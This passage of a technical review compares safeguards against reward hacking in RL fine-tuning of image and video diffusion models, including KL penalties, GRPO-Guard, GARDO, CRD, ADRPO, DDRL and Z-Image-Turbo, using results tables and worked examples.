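| Trained on | KL penalty | Result on that task | DeQA | Aesthetic predictor | ImageReward | PickScore on DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
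| GenEval | no | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | yes | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text rendering | no | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text rendering | yes | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

Without the penalty, training on GenEval or text rendering lowered every quality measure in the table. With it, the generator learned the task about as well and kept nearly all of its original quality, though the aesthetic rating fell slightly. PickScore training raised all four measures even without the penalty, whose visible benefit in that case was to preserve variety. Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps too much with the other measures for any damage to show. They also report that a few prompts led to reward hacking despite the penalty.

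### A penalty compared with early stopping

A penalty that only slowed training would be pointless, because a developer could get the same model sooner by stopping an unpenalised run early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that the penalty's effect in language models resembled early stopping. The study used a large reward model as the true reward, and the penalty did not measurably improve that reward when runs were compared at equal KL from the starting model.

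Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for image generators. In their training curves, the penalised runs eventually matched the unpenalised ones on the training reward and still had better image quality. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one compares models at equal KL, while Liu and colleagues compare them at equal reward. If a penalty lets a model earn the same reward while staying closer to its starting point, it can help at equal reward yet make no difference at equal KL.

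He and colleagues provide a further check in their paper on GARDO. They trained the same generator on GenEval with DiffusionNFT:

| Penalty | Updates | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 63% | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 |
| None | 400 | 94% | 21.85 | 5.66 | 4.23 |
| λ = 0.04 | 400 | 72% | 22.54 | 11.51 | 4.87 |
| λ = 0.04 | 1,200 | 90% | 21.96 | 10.04 | 4.55 |

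With three times as many updates, the penalised run came close to the unpenalised run on GenEval and had a far higher HPSv3 score, so the penalty did more than slow training. But all three held-out measures fell between update 400 and update 1,200, so the developer would still have needed to watch them and decide when to stop.

The table also shows the penalty's drawback, which Liu and colleagues describe only as longer training. After 400 updates, the penalised model had gained less than a third as much on GenEval as the unpenalised model.

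### Why clipping fails in flow models

GRPO has a second built-in safeguard, the clip on ρ, the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one. The clip removes the gradient once ρ rises above 1 + δ for a well-rewarded picture or falls below 1 − δ for a poorly rewarded one. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that only the lower limit had any effect in Flow-GRPO. In their training run, no ratio exceeded the upper limit at any denoising step, but many fell below the lower limit at the last step.

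The cause lies in the bell curves that the sampler draws from. If an update moves the centre of the curve by Δμ, and ε is the fresh noise in the sampled step, then apart from the sign convention for Δμ,

log ρ = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt) − Δμ·ε / (σ√Δt)

The second term is random and averages zero, but the first is always negative, so log ρ is centred below zero.

In an invented example, a picture consists of 40,000 numbers, an update moves the centre for each of them by 0.03 standard deviations, and the training program averages log ρ over all 40,000. The averaged log ρ has a mean of −0.00045 and a standard deviation of 0.00015. The clip limits in Flow-GRPO are 1 ± 0.0001, so about 99% of the ratios fall below the lower limit and almost none exceed the upper one. If the centre moves by only 0.005 standard deviations, hardly any ratio reaches either limit. The size of the movement depends on the noise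 level, so a single pair of limits can cut off most updates at one step and none at another.

Nothing therefore stops the generator from moving towards well-rewarded pictures, including those whose reward is mistaken. Wang and colleagues correct the ratio by adding the first term back and multiplying the result by σ√Δt. This leaves −Δμ·ε, which is centred on zero and no longer contains the noise settings. They also divide each step's loss by Δt, because gradient sizes in Flow-GRPO varied by a factor of about 20 between steps. With both changes, the factor fell to about 2.5.

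### Results with GRPO-Guard

Wang and colleagues added their correction to Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and to DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, without a KL penalty. To detect hacking, they computed a "gold score" from three reward models not used in training: HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which is based on a vision-language model. They divided each model's score by its score for the original generator and averaged the three ratios, so the original generator has a gold score of 1.00.

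| Generator | Trained on | Training reward, ordinary clipping | Training reward, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, ordinary clipping | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
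| FLUX.1-dev | Text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The gold score was higher with GRPO-Guard in all five comparisons, at almost the same training reward. In three of the four runs on rule-based rewards, GRPO-Guard brought the gold score back to about the original model's level. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion trained on GenEval, the gold score was still 11% below the original model's. That run would still count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the gold score is taken as a measure of true quality.

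Despite its name, the gold score is an average of reward models, and it can miss faults in the images. In the PickScore row, ordinary clipping raised it by 16%, yet the generator drew nearly the same face regardless of the starting noise and gave people distorted proportions.

In pictures saved from the text-rendering runs with ordinary clipping, hacking is visible from about the middle of training. Lettering took up more and more of each picture until the rest of the scene had almost disappeared. When Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their correction separately, centring the ratios greatly reduced the fall in the gold score. Evening out the spread of the ratios across steps reduced it further, but the training reward rose a little more slowly because the upper limit now removed many of the updates towards well-rewarded pictures.

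#### GRPO-Guard and the KL penalty

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares the correction with the standard KL penalty on the text-rendering task, running Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard each with and without a penalty of λ = 0.04. The penalty substantially slowed Flow-GRPO. GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher gold score, and it also beat penalised Flow-GRPO when it had the same penalty. The supplement plots these results without numerical values and covers only one task. It also tests only one penalty weight, so a better-chosen λ might narrow the gap.

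Clipping compares the generator with its own recent weights, so it limits how far one round of updates can go. It doesn't pull the generator back towards the original model, so many small updates can add up to a large change. A KL penalty or a distribution matching loss pulls harder the further the generator moves away. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even clipping that works as intended can't prevent hacking caused by the reward model's errors.

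### GARDO penalises only suspicious pictures

GARDO, a method from He et al., is designed to identify the pictures with inflated rewards and apply the KL penalty only to those. He et al. observe that a reward misdirects training only where it ranks pictures wrongly, and that a penalty elsewhere just delays learning.

It does this with two auxiliary reward models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each picture x, the training program computes a win rate w, the share of other pictures in the batch that x beats on a given reward. The suspicion score is

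U(x) = w(training reward of x) − average of w(auxiliary rewards of x)

If a picture beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward, its suspicion score is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. A picture that ranks higher on the auxiliary models than on the training reward gets a negative score, so it isn't penalized. At first the penalty applies to the 10% of pictures with the highest scores. That share grows by a tenth whenever the average suspicion score exceeds its recent maximum, and shrinks by a tenth whenever the average drops below its recent minimum. In practice the share stayed near 10%.

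GARDO also resets the reference model to a copy of the current generator whenever the KL loss passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. To encourage variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3, an image-recognition network. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so low-scoring pictures get no bonus for being unusual.

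The table compares GARDO with GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The fixed penalty has λ = 0.01 and applies to every picture. GARDO's penalty has λ = 0.04. The last column is the average DINOv3 distance between pictures generated from the same prompt.

| Trained on | Safeguard | Accuracy on that task | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic predictor | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | – | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
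| Text, 600 updates | none | 93% | 21.82 | 8.11 | 4.67 | 18.15 |
| Text, 600 updates | fixed penalty | 86% | 22.45 | 9.89 | 5.08 | 21.32 |
| Text, 600 updates | GARDO | 92% | 22.41 | 9.75 | 5.07 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, 2,000 updates | none | 95% | 21.92 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, 2,000 updates | fixed penalty | 81% | 22.50 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, 2,000 updates | GARDO | 95% | 22.34 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 24.95 |

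GARDO learned almost as fast as unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage. PickScore and HPSv3 are the fairest tests of quality here, because GARDO used the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to help choose which pictures to penalise. On GenEval, GARDO left both scores slightly below the original model's, while the fixed penalty raised both. The fixed penalty protected quality better over the same number of updates, but its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than GARDO's. He and colleagues list only one fixed λ for each task, so the table doesn't show whether another value would have given a better compromise.

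The selective penalty provided only part of the protection. Without the variety bonus, the GenEval run reached the same 95% accuracy, but its HPSv3 score was only 8.61. Extending the full method's text-rendering run from 600 to 1,400 updates raised accuracy from 92% to 96% but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51, which suggests a slow drift continued.

GARDO did better still with DiffusionNFT, reaching a GenEval accuracy of 95%, a PickScore of 22.59 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17 after 400 updates. All three were higher than with the fixed penalty after either 400 or 1,200 updates. He and colleagues also tried adding the auxiliary models to the reward, with weights of 0.8 for text accuracy and 0.1 for each of the other two, but text accuracy rose much more slowly. Using the auxiliary models to decide where the penalty applies avoids this slowdown, but it works only if those models can detect the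 fault. If all three rewards favour smooth pictures with little detail, the method won't single out such pictures for the penalty.

### Does a fixed reference block improvement?

He et al. reset the reference because they think a fixed one eventually stops progress. As the generator improves, it moves away from the reference, so the penalty grows and the reward has less influence. Their Proposition 1 also implies that a good picture the original model almost never produces stays rare at the penalised optimum.

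They tested this by training the generator to draw one to nine objects and then asking for ten or eleven. Each trained model had 2,000 updates.

| Training | Accuracy on trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

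The stronger fixed penalty clearly limited the generator's progress. But with the weaker one, the generator did about as well on ten and eleven objects as it did with no penalty, so a fixed reference doesn't by itself prevent a new skill from emerging. GARDO's advantage on ten objects may also come from its variety bonus, since no run changes only the reference. Every run stops after the same number of updates, so we can't tell whether progress was blocked or just slow. Liu and colleagues kept their reference fixed and still reached 95% on GenEval with more training, which suggests that a fixed reference only slows progress on that task.

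Resetting the reference also weakens the protection. Suppose a universal penalty has weight λ and training reaches the optimum before each reset. After the first round, the generator's distribution is the teacher's multiplied by exp(R̃/λ). This distribution becomes the new reference, and the second round multiplies it by the same factor. After k rounds the total factor is exp(k·R̃/λ), the same as from a single fixed penalty of weight λ/k. GARDO resets at least every 100 updates, or about 20 times in the GenEval run. Each round stops far short of its optimum, so the real effect is smaller, but the penalty still limits how fast the generator moves away from the teacher more than how far it ends up.

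Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that their generator learned text rendering sooner when the reference followed it closely. But the generator's KL divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and its pictures collapsed into plain lettering on flat backgrounds.

### Penalties that depend on the reward

Zhu and colleagues' method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), trains the generator towards the reward-tilted distribution of a reference model that is slowly updated to follow it. The normaliser Z is the same for every picture made from one prompt, so CRD removes it by comparing each picture with a weighted average of the group made from that prompt. Training then adjusts the pictures' probabilities until the differences between their log ratios to the reference, multiplied by λ, match the differences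 between their rewards.

A second penalty ties the generator to the fixed original model, using the original's velocity with classifier-free guidance:

λ · (picture's reward, scaled from 0 to 1) · ‖v − v_guided original‖²

With no reward, training on this kind of penalty would teach the generator to reproduce guided pictures without the extra computation that guidance requires. CRD thus already combines a reward with a form of distillation. But it matches the teacher's velocity at each noisy picture instead of comparing output distributions, and the generator still uses many sampling steps.

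On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CRD reached 93% on GenEval, against 95% for Flow-GRPO with its KL penalty. CRD scored higher on aesthetics (5.44 against 5.25) and slightly higher on PickScore (22.48 against 22.37), but slightly lower on ImageReward. On text rendering, both reached 92% with similar image quality. Zhu and colleagues report faster training as CRD's main gain over Flow-GRPO. In the same text-rendering comparison, DiffusionNFT reached 97%, but its ImageReward was −0.81, against 0.87 for the original model.

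CRD's penalty is strongest for pictures with high rewards, on the reasoning that bad pictures need room to change and that hacking occurs among the apparent successes. ADRPO, a method from late 2025, does the reverse. Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, set each picture's penalty weight to

λ₀ − A

where A is the picture's advantage over the average for its prompt. With their settings for images, λ₀ is 1 and A stays between −1 and 1. A picture with an advantage of 1 carries no penalty, while one with an advantage of −1 carries twice the normal penalty. This makes sense if the reward is reliable. If it isn't, a picture that exploits the reward model gets a high advantage and escapes the penalty.

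Fan, Wei and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. ADRPO raised that score from 29.27 to 32.97, while an earlier method with a fixed penalty raised it to 31.42. ADRPO also did better on measures outside the reward. Its PickScore was 22.78, compared with 20.97 for the earlier method and 20.81 for the original model. Its aesthetic rating was 6.27, compared with 5.29 for the earlier method and 5.53 for the original model. However, ADRPO also trains the generator to move away from poor pictures, whereas the earlier method only gave them less weight, so the comparison doesn't show how much the variable penalty contributed.

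The difference between their rewards helps explain why CRD and ADRPO both succeeded with opposite rules. CRD used rule-based rewards, which a generator can satisfy with ugly pictures, so a strong penalty on high-reward pictures could prevent reward hacking. ADRPO used a CLIP score, which is computed from the whole picture and prompt, and in these runs higher scores went with better results on the held-out measures. Neither paper tested the other's rule on its own reward.

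### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a CVPR 2026 paper, leave out the teacher and change the reward's gradient. They compare hacking with adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier give a confident wrong answer. A generator trained through the reward model could learn similar tricks. Their remedy is to score each picture by the worst reward in a small neighbourhood around it. They approximate this with one step of length ρ against the reward's gradient:

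flattened reward of x ≈ R̃( x − ρ·∇R̃(x)/‖∇R̃(x)‖ )

A reward that depends on a precise pattern of pixels drops sharply after this step, while one based on robust features barely changes. The method also takes a similar step in the generator's weights before it computes the gradient.

In a DRaFT run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward, the sharper the reward was around the generated pictures, the lower their PickScore (a correlation of −0.80). This is only suggestive, because both can change simply as training continues. Comparisons of training with and without flattening are stronger evidence. On the HPSv2 test prompts, AlignProp, which also backpropagates through the reward model, lowered the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, it raised PickScore to 21.53, and the HPSv2.1 training reward reached 32.02 instead of 24.93. The effect was much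 smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where the original model had a PickScore of 22.40 and ReFL had 22.37 without flattening and 22.41 with it.

Seventeen people judged the visual quality of pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and preferred the versions with flattening about 57% to 65% of the time. Kim and Sim consider this study too small to be conclusive. Flattening should also do little about a broad bias. If a reward model gives higher scores to strong colour across a wide range of pictures, the neighbours of an over-saturated picture score almost as highly as the picture itself.

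### Comparisons with a distribution matching loss

GRPO-Guard, GARDO, ADRPO, CRD and reward flattening were all compared with ordinary reward training or fixed penalties, and none of their main experiments includes a distribution matching loss. Jiang and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using a few-step student of SD3-Medium, and found that the matching loss gave better held-out results than the usual regularisers of ReFL, GRPO and DPO. However, those regularisers kept the student near its partly distilled state rather than near the original teacher.

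When Fan, Sun and colleagues ran a comparison with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they also changed the number of sampling steps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the safeguard.

A fair test of the newer methods would use the same few-step student for each. GRPO-Guard needs a probability for each sampling step, so it could work only with students whose steps include known amounts of random noise. GARDO's suspicion score and the flattened reward can be computed from finished pictures alone, though flattening also requires a differentiable reward. Developers could therefore add either one to a distribution matching loss.

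## Human votes and reports from released models

Most of the comparisons so far rely on automatic measures, which can miss the same flaws that a reward model misses. The largest test with human judges is in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which used about a million GPU hours and collected almost ten thousand votes, mostly on videos. The paper didn't test a distribution matching loss, but its method, DDRL, ties the generator to real data or to the teacher's own output. Its explanation of why ordinary KL penalties fail might also apply to distillation.

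### Votes against the original model

Ye and colleagues trained 2-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, a video generator from NVIDIA. One reward was VideoAlign, a fine-tuned vision-language model that rates visual quality, motion and match with the prompt. The other averaged five measures from the VBench benchmark, such as smoothness of motion. They compared DDRL with DanceGRPO, which they ran without a KL penalty, and with Flow-GRPO, which has a per-step penalty. Voters saw two videos for the same prompt side by side in random order and chose the better one or called a tie.

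In the first test, each method trained on VideoAlign for 256 iterations, and voters compared the resulting videos with those from the original model. The table is based on the assumption that the bars in the published chart follow the order of its legend.

| Method | Penalty weight λ | Trained model preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | none | 6% | 62% | 32% |
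| Flow-GRPO | 0.001 | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.01 | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| DDRL | 0.01 | 32% | 52% | 16% |

People preferred the original videos to those from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, even though both methods had raised the reward. This is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with human votes in place of the true reward. DanceGRPO's videos were too colourful and stylised and ignored parts of the prompt, while Flow-GRPO's were blurry and jittery.

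Increasing Flow-GRPO's penalty tenfold halved the trained model's share of losses, but voters still chose the original model about five times as often. DanceGRPO, which used no penalty, lost less often than Flow-GRPO. This doesn't show that penalties do harm, because the two methods also sampled videos differently during training.

### Votes against DDRL

For the main results, Ye and colleagues stopped every method after 128 iterations, because the models in the longer runs had hacked the reward so badly that votes on them would have been uninformative. They also lowered the learning rate for the larger model. This time voters compared each model with DDRL instead of with the original model. The vote margins below are for the smaller generator trained on VideoAlign. Each margin is the percentage of comparisons a model won minus the percentage DDRL won.

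| Model | Vote margin, text to video | Reward | Vote margin, image to video | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −22.9 | 0.408 | −4.2 | 0.079 |
| DanceGRPO | −10.5 | 0.715 | −6.4 | 0.254 |
| Flow-GRPO | −6.7 | 0.408 | −13.0 | 0.069 |
| DDRL | – | 0.604 | – | 0.177 |

DanceGRPO earned the highest reward on both text to video and image to video, but voters preferred DDRL. Ye and colleagues treat it as a likely sign of hacking when a model earns a higher reward than another but voters prefer the other. This is a looser test than requiring the model to do worse with voters than the original model it was trained from. On text to video, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by much less than the original did, so voters would probably have preferred it to the original. On image to video, its reward more than tripled, but it lost to DDRL by slightly more than the original did.

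The full results cover two rewards, two model sizes and two tasks, giving 16 results for the rival methods. In 12 of them, the rival's margin against DDRL was better than the original model's. In the other four it was worse, and the reward had risen in only two of those. Stopping early therefore removed most of the hacking that was clear after 256 iterations.

Many of the margins are also small enough to be due to chance. If the roughly 9,600 votes were spread evenly, each of the 24 comparisons with DDRL had about 400. With half of them ties, chance alone could produce a margin of up to about 7 points, and 13 of the 24 margins are smaller. But all 24 favour DDRL, so chance is unlikely to explain its overall lead. A more serious concern is that half of the 15 voters had co-written the paper. They didn't know which model had made each video, but they may have recognised the style of their own.

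The average reward also hid a decline in prompt match. In text-to-video generation, DanceGRPO raised the smaller model's VideoAlign ratings for motion from −0.45 to 0.16 and for visual quality from −0.01 to 0.49, but lowered its rating for prompt match from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL raised all three. Ye and colleagues regard a trade-off like DanceGRPO's as a signal of hacking, but avoiding one doesn't guarantee that people will like the result best. Flow-GRPO also raised all three ratings in the larger model, and voters still preferred DDRL.

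### A penalty that depends on unfamiliar samples

Ye and colleagues blame the fact that a reverse KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference on noisy videos that the trained model produces. As the reward changes the model, those videos become unlike anything in the reference's training data. NVIDIA's summary describes the reference as "barely trained" there. Small departures at each denoising step can also add up, so the final steps may start from very unusual inputs. The reference still makes a prediction for each input, but that prediction may be a poor guide to what a good video looks like.

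Ye and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with λ = 0.1, ten times its usual weight. The KL divergence was stable from the middle of training onwards, but videos from a later checkpoint had noise textures. They conclude from this that controlling the reverse KL is not enough.

The run supports that conclusion better than it supports the explanation, because a KL can be stable without being small. Suppose a fault appears in 0.1% of the reference's videos. A model that produces only videos with this fault can have a KL of log 1,000, or about 6.9, which is tiny when spread over the millions of numbers that describe a video. The fault could therefore appear in every video the model makes, even if the reference's predictions were accurate everywhere. Researchers would have to test the reference's predictions on the faulty videos to tell the two explanations apart.

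Researchers have observed the mechanism more directly in language models. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) examines student models that learn from a teacher's predictions on text the students wrote. Some students began repeating the same passage. When the text already contained sixteen repetitions, the KL between student and teacher was 63 times lower, because the teacher also assigned high probability to further repetition. The measured disagreement was therefore very small when the student most needed correction. An image model could fail in the same way if a noisy picture already contained an artificial texture and the reference predicted more of it.

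### Using data as the penalty

DDRL replaces the reverse KL with a forward KL, which averages over data instead of the trained model's samples, so the reference is never evaluated on videos unlike its training data. But swapping the direction alone would change the optimal distribution. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to produce two images and their rewards differ by 2λ. At the optimum, the better-rewarded image is 7.4 times as common as the other under a reverse KL penalty, but only 4.2 times as common under a forward KL penalty.

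Ye and colleagues restore the usual target by changing the reward term as well. In this text's notation, they maximise

−(average over the student's samples of exp(−(R̃(x) − c)/λ)) − KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the data distribution, q is the student's and c = λ·log Z. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

exp(−(R̃(x) − c)/λ) = p(x)/q(x)

and therefore q(x) = p(x)·exp(R̃(x)/λ)/Z, the reward-tilted distribution again. These probabilities already add up to 1, so the solution needs no further correction.

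The forward KL is also easy to train on. Taken over whole noising paths, it reduces to the ordinary diffusion loss, apart from a constant and the weights given to different noise levels. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. The program draws a prompt and a matching video from the data.
2. The generator makes eight videos for the prompt, and the reward model scores them.
3. A policy gradient makes the better-scoring videos more likely.
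4. The program adds noise to the video from the data, and the generator trains to predict that noise.

The penalty consists entirely of the last step, so the program doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory. The data can be real videos or ones the reference model generated beforehand. *SHIFT* (2026), another method for video generators, has a similar target and also trains on a mix of real data and the generator's own samples.

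#### The gap between the theorem and the training runs

Ye and colleagues left the exponential out of the reward term when they ran their algorithm, to keep reward scales comparable with those of the other methods. The objective is then once more an ordinary average reward minus a forward KL, so the problem with the simple swap returns and the theorem about the reward-tilted distribution no longer applies.

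An ordinary forward KL penalty also does little to limit rare faults. In the earlier example with three kinds of image, grid artifacts made up 0.1% of the teacher's images and, under a reverse KL penalty at λ = 0.02, 4% of the best student's. With a forward KL penalty at the same λ and an unmodified reward, they would make up 74%. The forward KL penalty rises when the student makes sound images less common, but it does not rise just because a rare fault becomes common.

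Something else must therefore explain DDRL's success in the votes. Perhaps continued training on real videos preserves the network's general ability to generate them, so that reward training damages it less. The runs were also short and probably stopped far from any optimum. When Ye and colleagues doubled DDRL's training to 256 iterations, the text-to-video reward rose from 0.604 to 0.627, and they report that voters liked the videos at least as much.

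They also suggest using the diffusion loss as a warning sign for other methods. They say that if a trained model's loss on real data has risen by more than 10%, most of its output is hacked. This would be a less independent check for DDRL, which trains on that loss.

### Text rendering with the teacher's own pictures

Ye and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text in images, using pictures generated by the original model as the data. With this data, DDRL combines reward training with distillation, because the generator learns to reproduce the teacher's samples while it learns from the reward. It differs from distribution matching in the direction of its KL divergence and in keeping a many-step sampler.

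They chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy. The vote margin again compares each method with DDRL, and the last two columns are held-out measures.

| Model | Vote margin | Text accuracy (trained on) | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 57% | 0.321 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | −53.0 | 85% | 0.309 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | −22.1 | 85% | 0.313 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0 | 82% | 0.320 | 1.14 |

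These margins are far larger than most of the video margins, and the held-out measures rank the trained models in the same order. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO tended to produce simplified pictures filled with large, central lettering. DDRL kept the original model's scenery and realism, although many of the teacher's pictures it trained on had spelling mistakes. It gave up two or three percentage points of text accuracy.

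This is the best human evidence that training on a teacher's output can limit reward hacking in images. It covers one generator and one reward, and includes no votes comparing the results with the original model's. DDRL also used a lower learning rate than Flow-GRPO's usual setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

A different safeguard worked less well with a learned preference reward. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), an adversarial reward based on the image-recognition network DINO improved human ratings for aesthetics, prompt match and quality. When the reward was PickScore, which is learned from human preferences, training tended to lower image quality.

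### Distribution matching and unfamiliar pictures

A distribution matching loss also evaluates the teacher on the student's own pictures, so it might have the weakness that Ye and colleagues describe. However, it first adds fresh noise to a finished picture, while a per-step penalty uses the intermediate pictures from sampling, where errors from earlier steps may have accumulated. Fresh noise always has the right statistics, which removes that part of the problem, but the picture underneath may still be unlike anything in the teacher's training data.

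Adding noise makes the teacher's input more like its training data. *Score Jacobian Chaining* (2022) had already used this remedy in 3D generation. But light noise leaves a picture's artifacts visible, and according to *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM* (2024), the teacher's predictions may then become unreliable.

More noise makes the teacher more reliable but less useful for correcting fine texture. Suppose a student adds a checkerboard of strength 0.1 to each of the 10,000 numbers that describe a picture. The pattern's total size is 0.1·√10,000 = 10, and after mixing at noise level t, it stands out from the noise by 10·(1 − t)/t standard deviations. At t = 0.9 that is only about 1, so the input resembles the teacher's training data, but the teacher can hardly detect the fault. At t = 0.1 it is 90, so the fault is obvious, but the input is far outside the training data.

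A teacher can predict well even on an unfamiliar input. In the checkerboard experiment from *Decoupled DMD*, the teacher's prediction left out the checkerboard pattern, so the matching loss could have corrected it. Zhu and colleagues provide more evidence that noising finished pictures can work. They added their adaptive KL penalty to DiffusionNFT, which trains on noised finished pictures, and found fewer blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

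However, other distillation research suggests that the danger is real. *SGMD* (2026) avoids sending gradients back through the teacher because they can be unreliable when the student's pictures are unfamiliar to the teacher, and can grow during backpropagation. *Optimizing Few-Step Generation with Adaptive Matching Distillation* (2026) describes a "Forbidden Zone" of pictures for which the teacher's score is misleading. It uses a low reward to identify these pictures, then reweights the teacher's and tracking network's contributions to move the student away from them. This may help a student whose early pictures are simply bad, but the method would miss hacked pictures because they have a high reward.

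No one seems to have published a test of whether the diagnosis applies to reward training with a distribution matching loss. Researchers could collect pictures from a student as its reward rises, add noise at several levels and check whether the matching update removes or strengthens each visible fault. They could also train copies of the same student with a matching loss, with DDRL's data loss and with both. *DMAD* (2026) trains students on signals from both the teacher and real data, and uses the gap between the two to adjust the teacher's weight at each noise level. This reduces dependence on the teacher, but it is meant to improve distillation, not to protect against reward hacking.

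Another option is to compare finished pictures with each other. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give each picture extra reward for resembling the original model's pictures and for differing from others in its group. This extra reward needs samples from the original model but no predictions about the trained model's pictures. At equal reward, it reduced drift from the original by up to 12% compared with KL-penalised training. They also kept an ordinary KL-style penalty for stability, so their results don't show that the extra reward is enough by itself.

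### Z-Image-Turbo

The best-known released model trained with both a reward and distribution matching is Z-Image-Turbo, the fast version of Alibaba's 6-billion-parameter generator Z-Image. Its developers used DMDR, and *Z-Image* credits the matching term with "effectively preventing reward hacking".

The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures generated from the same prompts by the original model, a student from standard DMD, one from *Decoupled DMD*, and the final student with the reward added. The final student's pictures look good, which suggests that it didn't collapse. But none of the pictures come from a student trained on the reward without the matching term, so they can't show whether that term prevented collapse. The report also doesn't include how much the reward rose. If the reward had little influence, there may have been little hacking to prevent.

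Z-Image-Turbo came eighth overall and first among open models on Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, where people choose between two unlabelled pictures. It came fourth in human votes on Alibaba's own leaderboard. In a separate study, three annotators judged each of 222 comparisons between Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev, a generator about five times as large. They preferred Z-Image in 46% and FLUX.2-dev in 13%.

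These results show that people like the finished models, but they are weak evidence that the matching term limits reward hacking. The votes depend on every part of development, including the data, fine-tuning on selected pictures and the two later rounds of preference training. A vote between the distilled students with and without the reward would be more informative. Adding a student trained without the matching term to that vote would test whether the term limits reward hacking.

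Automatic benchmarks can partly check for hidden damage. On OneIG, a benchmark with separate scores for different skills, the fast model scored 0.840 for following English prompts, against 0.881 for the full model, while its text-rendering score rose slightly, from 0.987 to 0.994. The fast model lost some ability to follow prompts but did not collapse. The loss could come from the reward or from the cut to 8 evaluations. The report doesn't give benchmark scores for the student before reward training, which would distinguish between these causes.

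### Other released models

The developer of Cosmos2.5 trained the released models with DDRL and published large-scale human votes on this safeguard, which developers rarely do. Reports on other models more often describe the safeguard without testing it separately.

*Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a report on a family of image and video generators, describes an unusual reward. Its developers fine-tuned a vision-language model to compare two pictures, but collected no human votes for this. They assumed that real pictures from their selected dataset were better than those from the fine-tuned generator, which in turn were better than those from its earlier version. In reward training, the generator's picture competes with a real one, and the reward is the probability that the generated picture is better:

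loss = 1 − R̃(generated picture, real picture) + λ·KL

The comparison with a real picture gives the generator a concrete standard, and the reward can't exceed 1. But the reward model learned to identify where a picture came from, which is only a rough guide to quality. It might have learned to recognise camera noise or a typical composition, and the generator could then earn reward by copying those features.

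As the reward model's training continued, its scores on test pictures bunched around a single value. The developers took this as a sign of overfitting and used an earlier version from step 1,300. They also used a KL penalty over the last few denoising steps to keep the generator close to its previous state. This penalty uses the generator's own samples, so it has the weakness that Ye and colleagues describe.

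*AR-GRPO* (2025), a method for autoregressive generators like Janus-Pro, rounds HPSv2 and CLIP rewards to three levels, so a small exploit often doesn't raise the rounded reward. However, training also uses the original rewards, so small exploits can still be rewarded.

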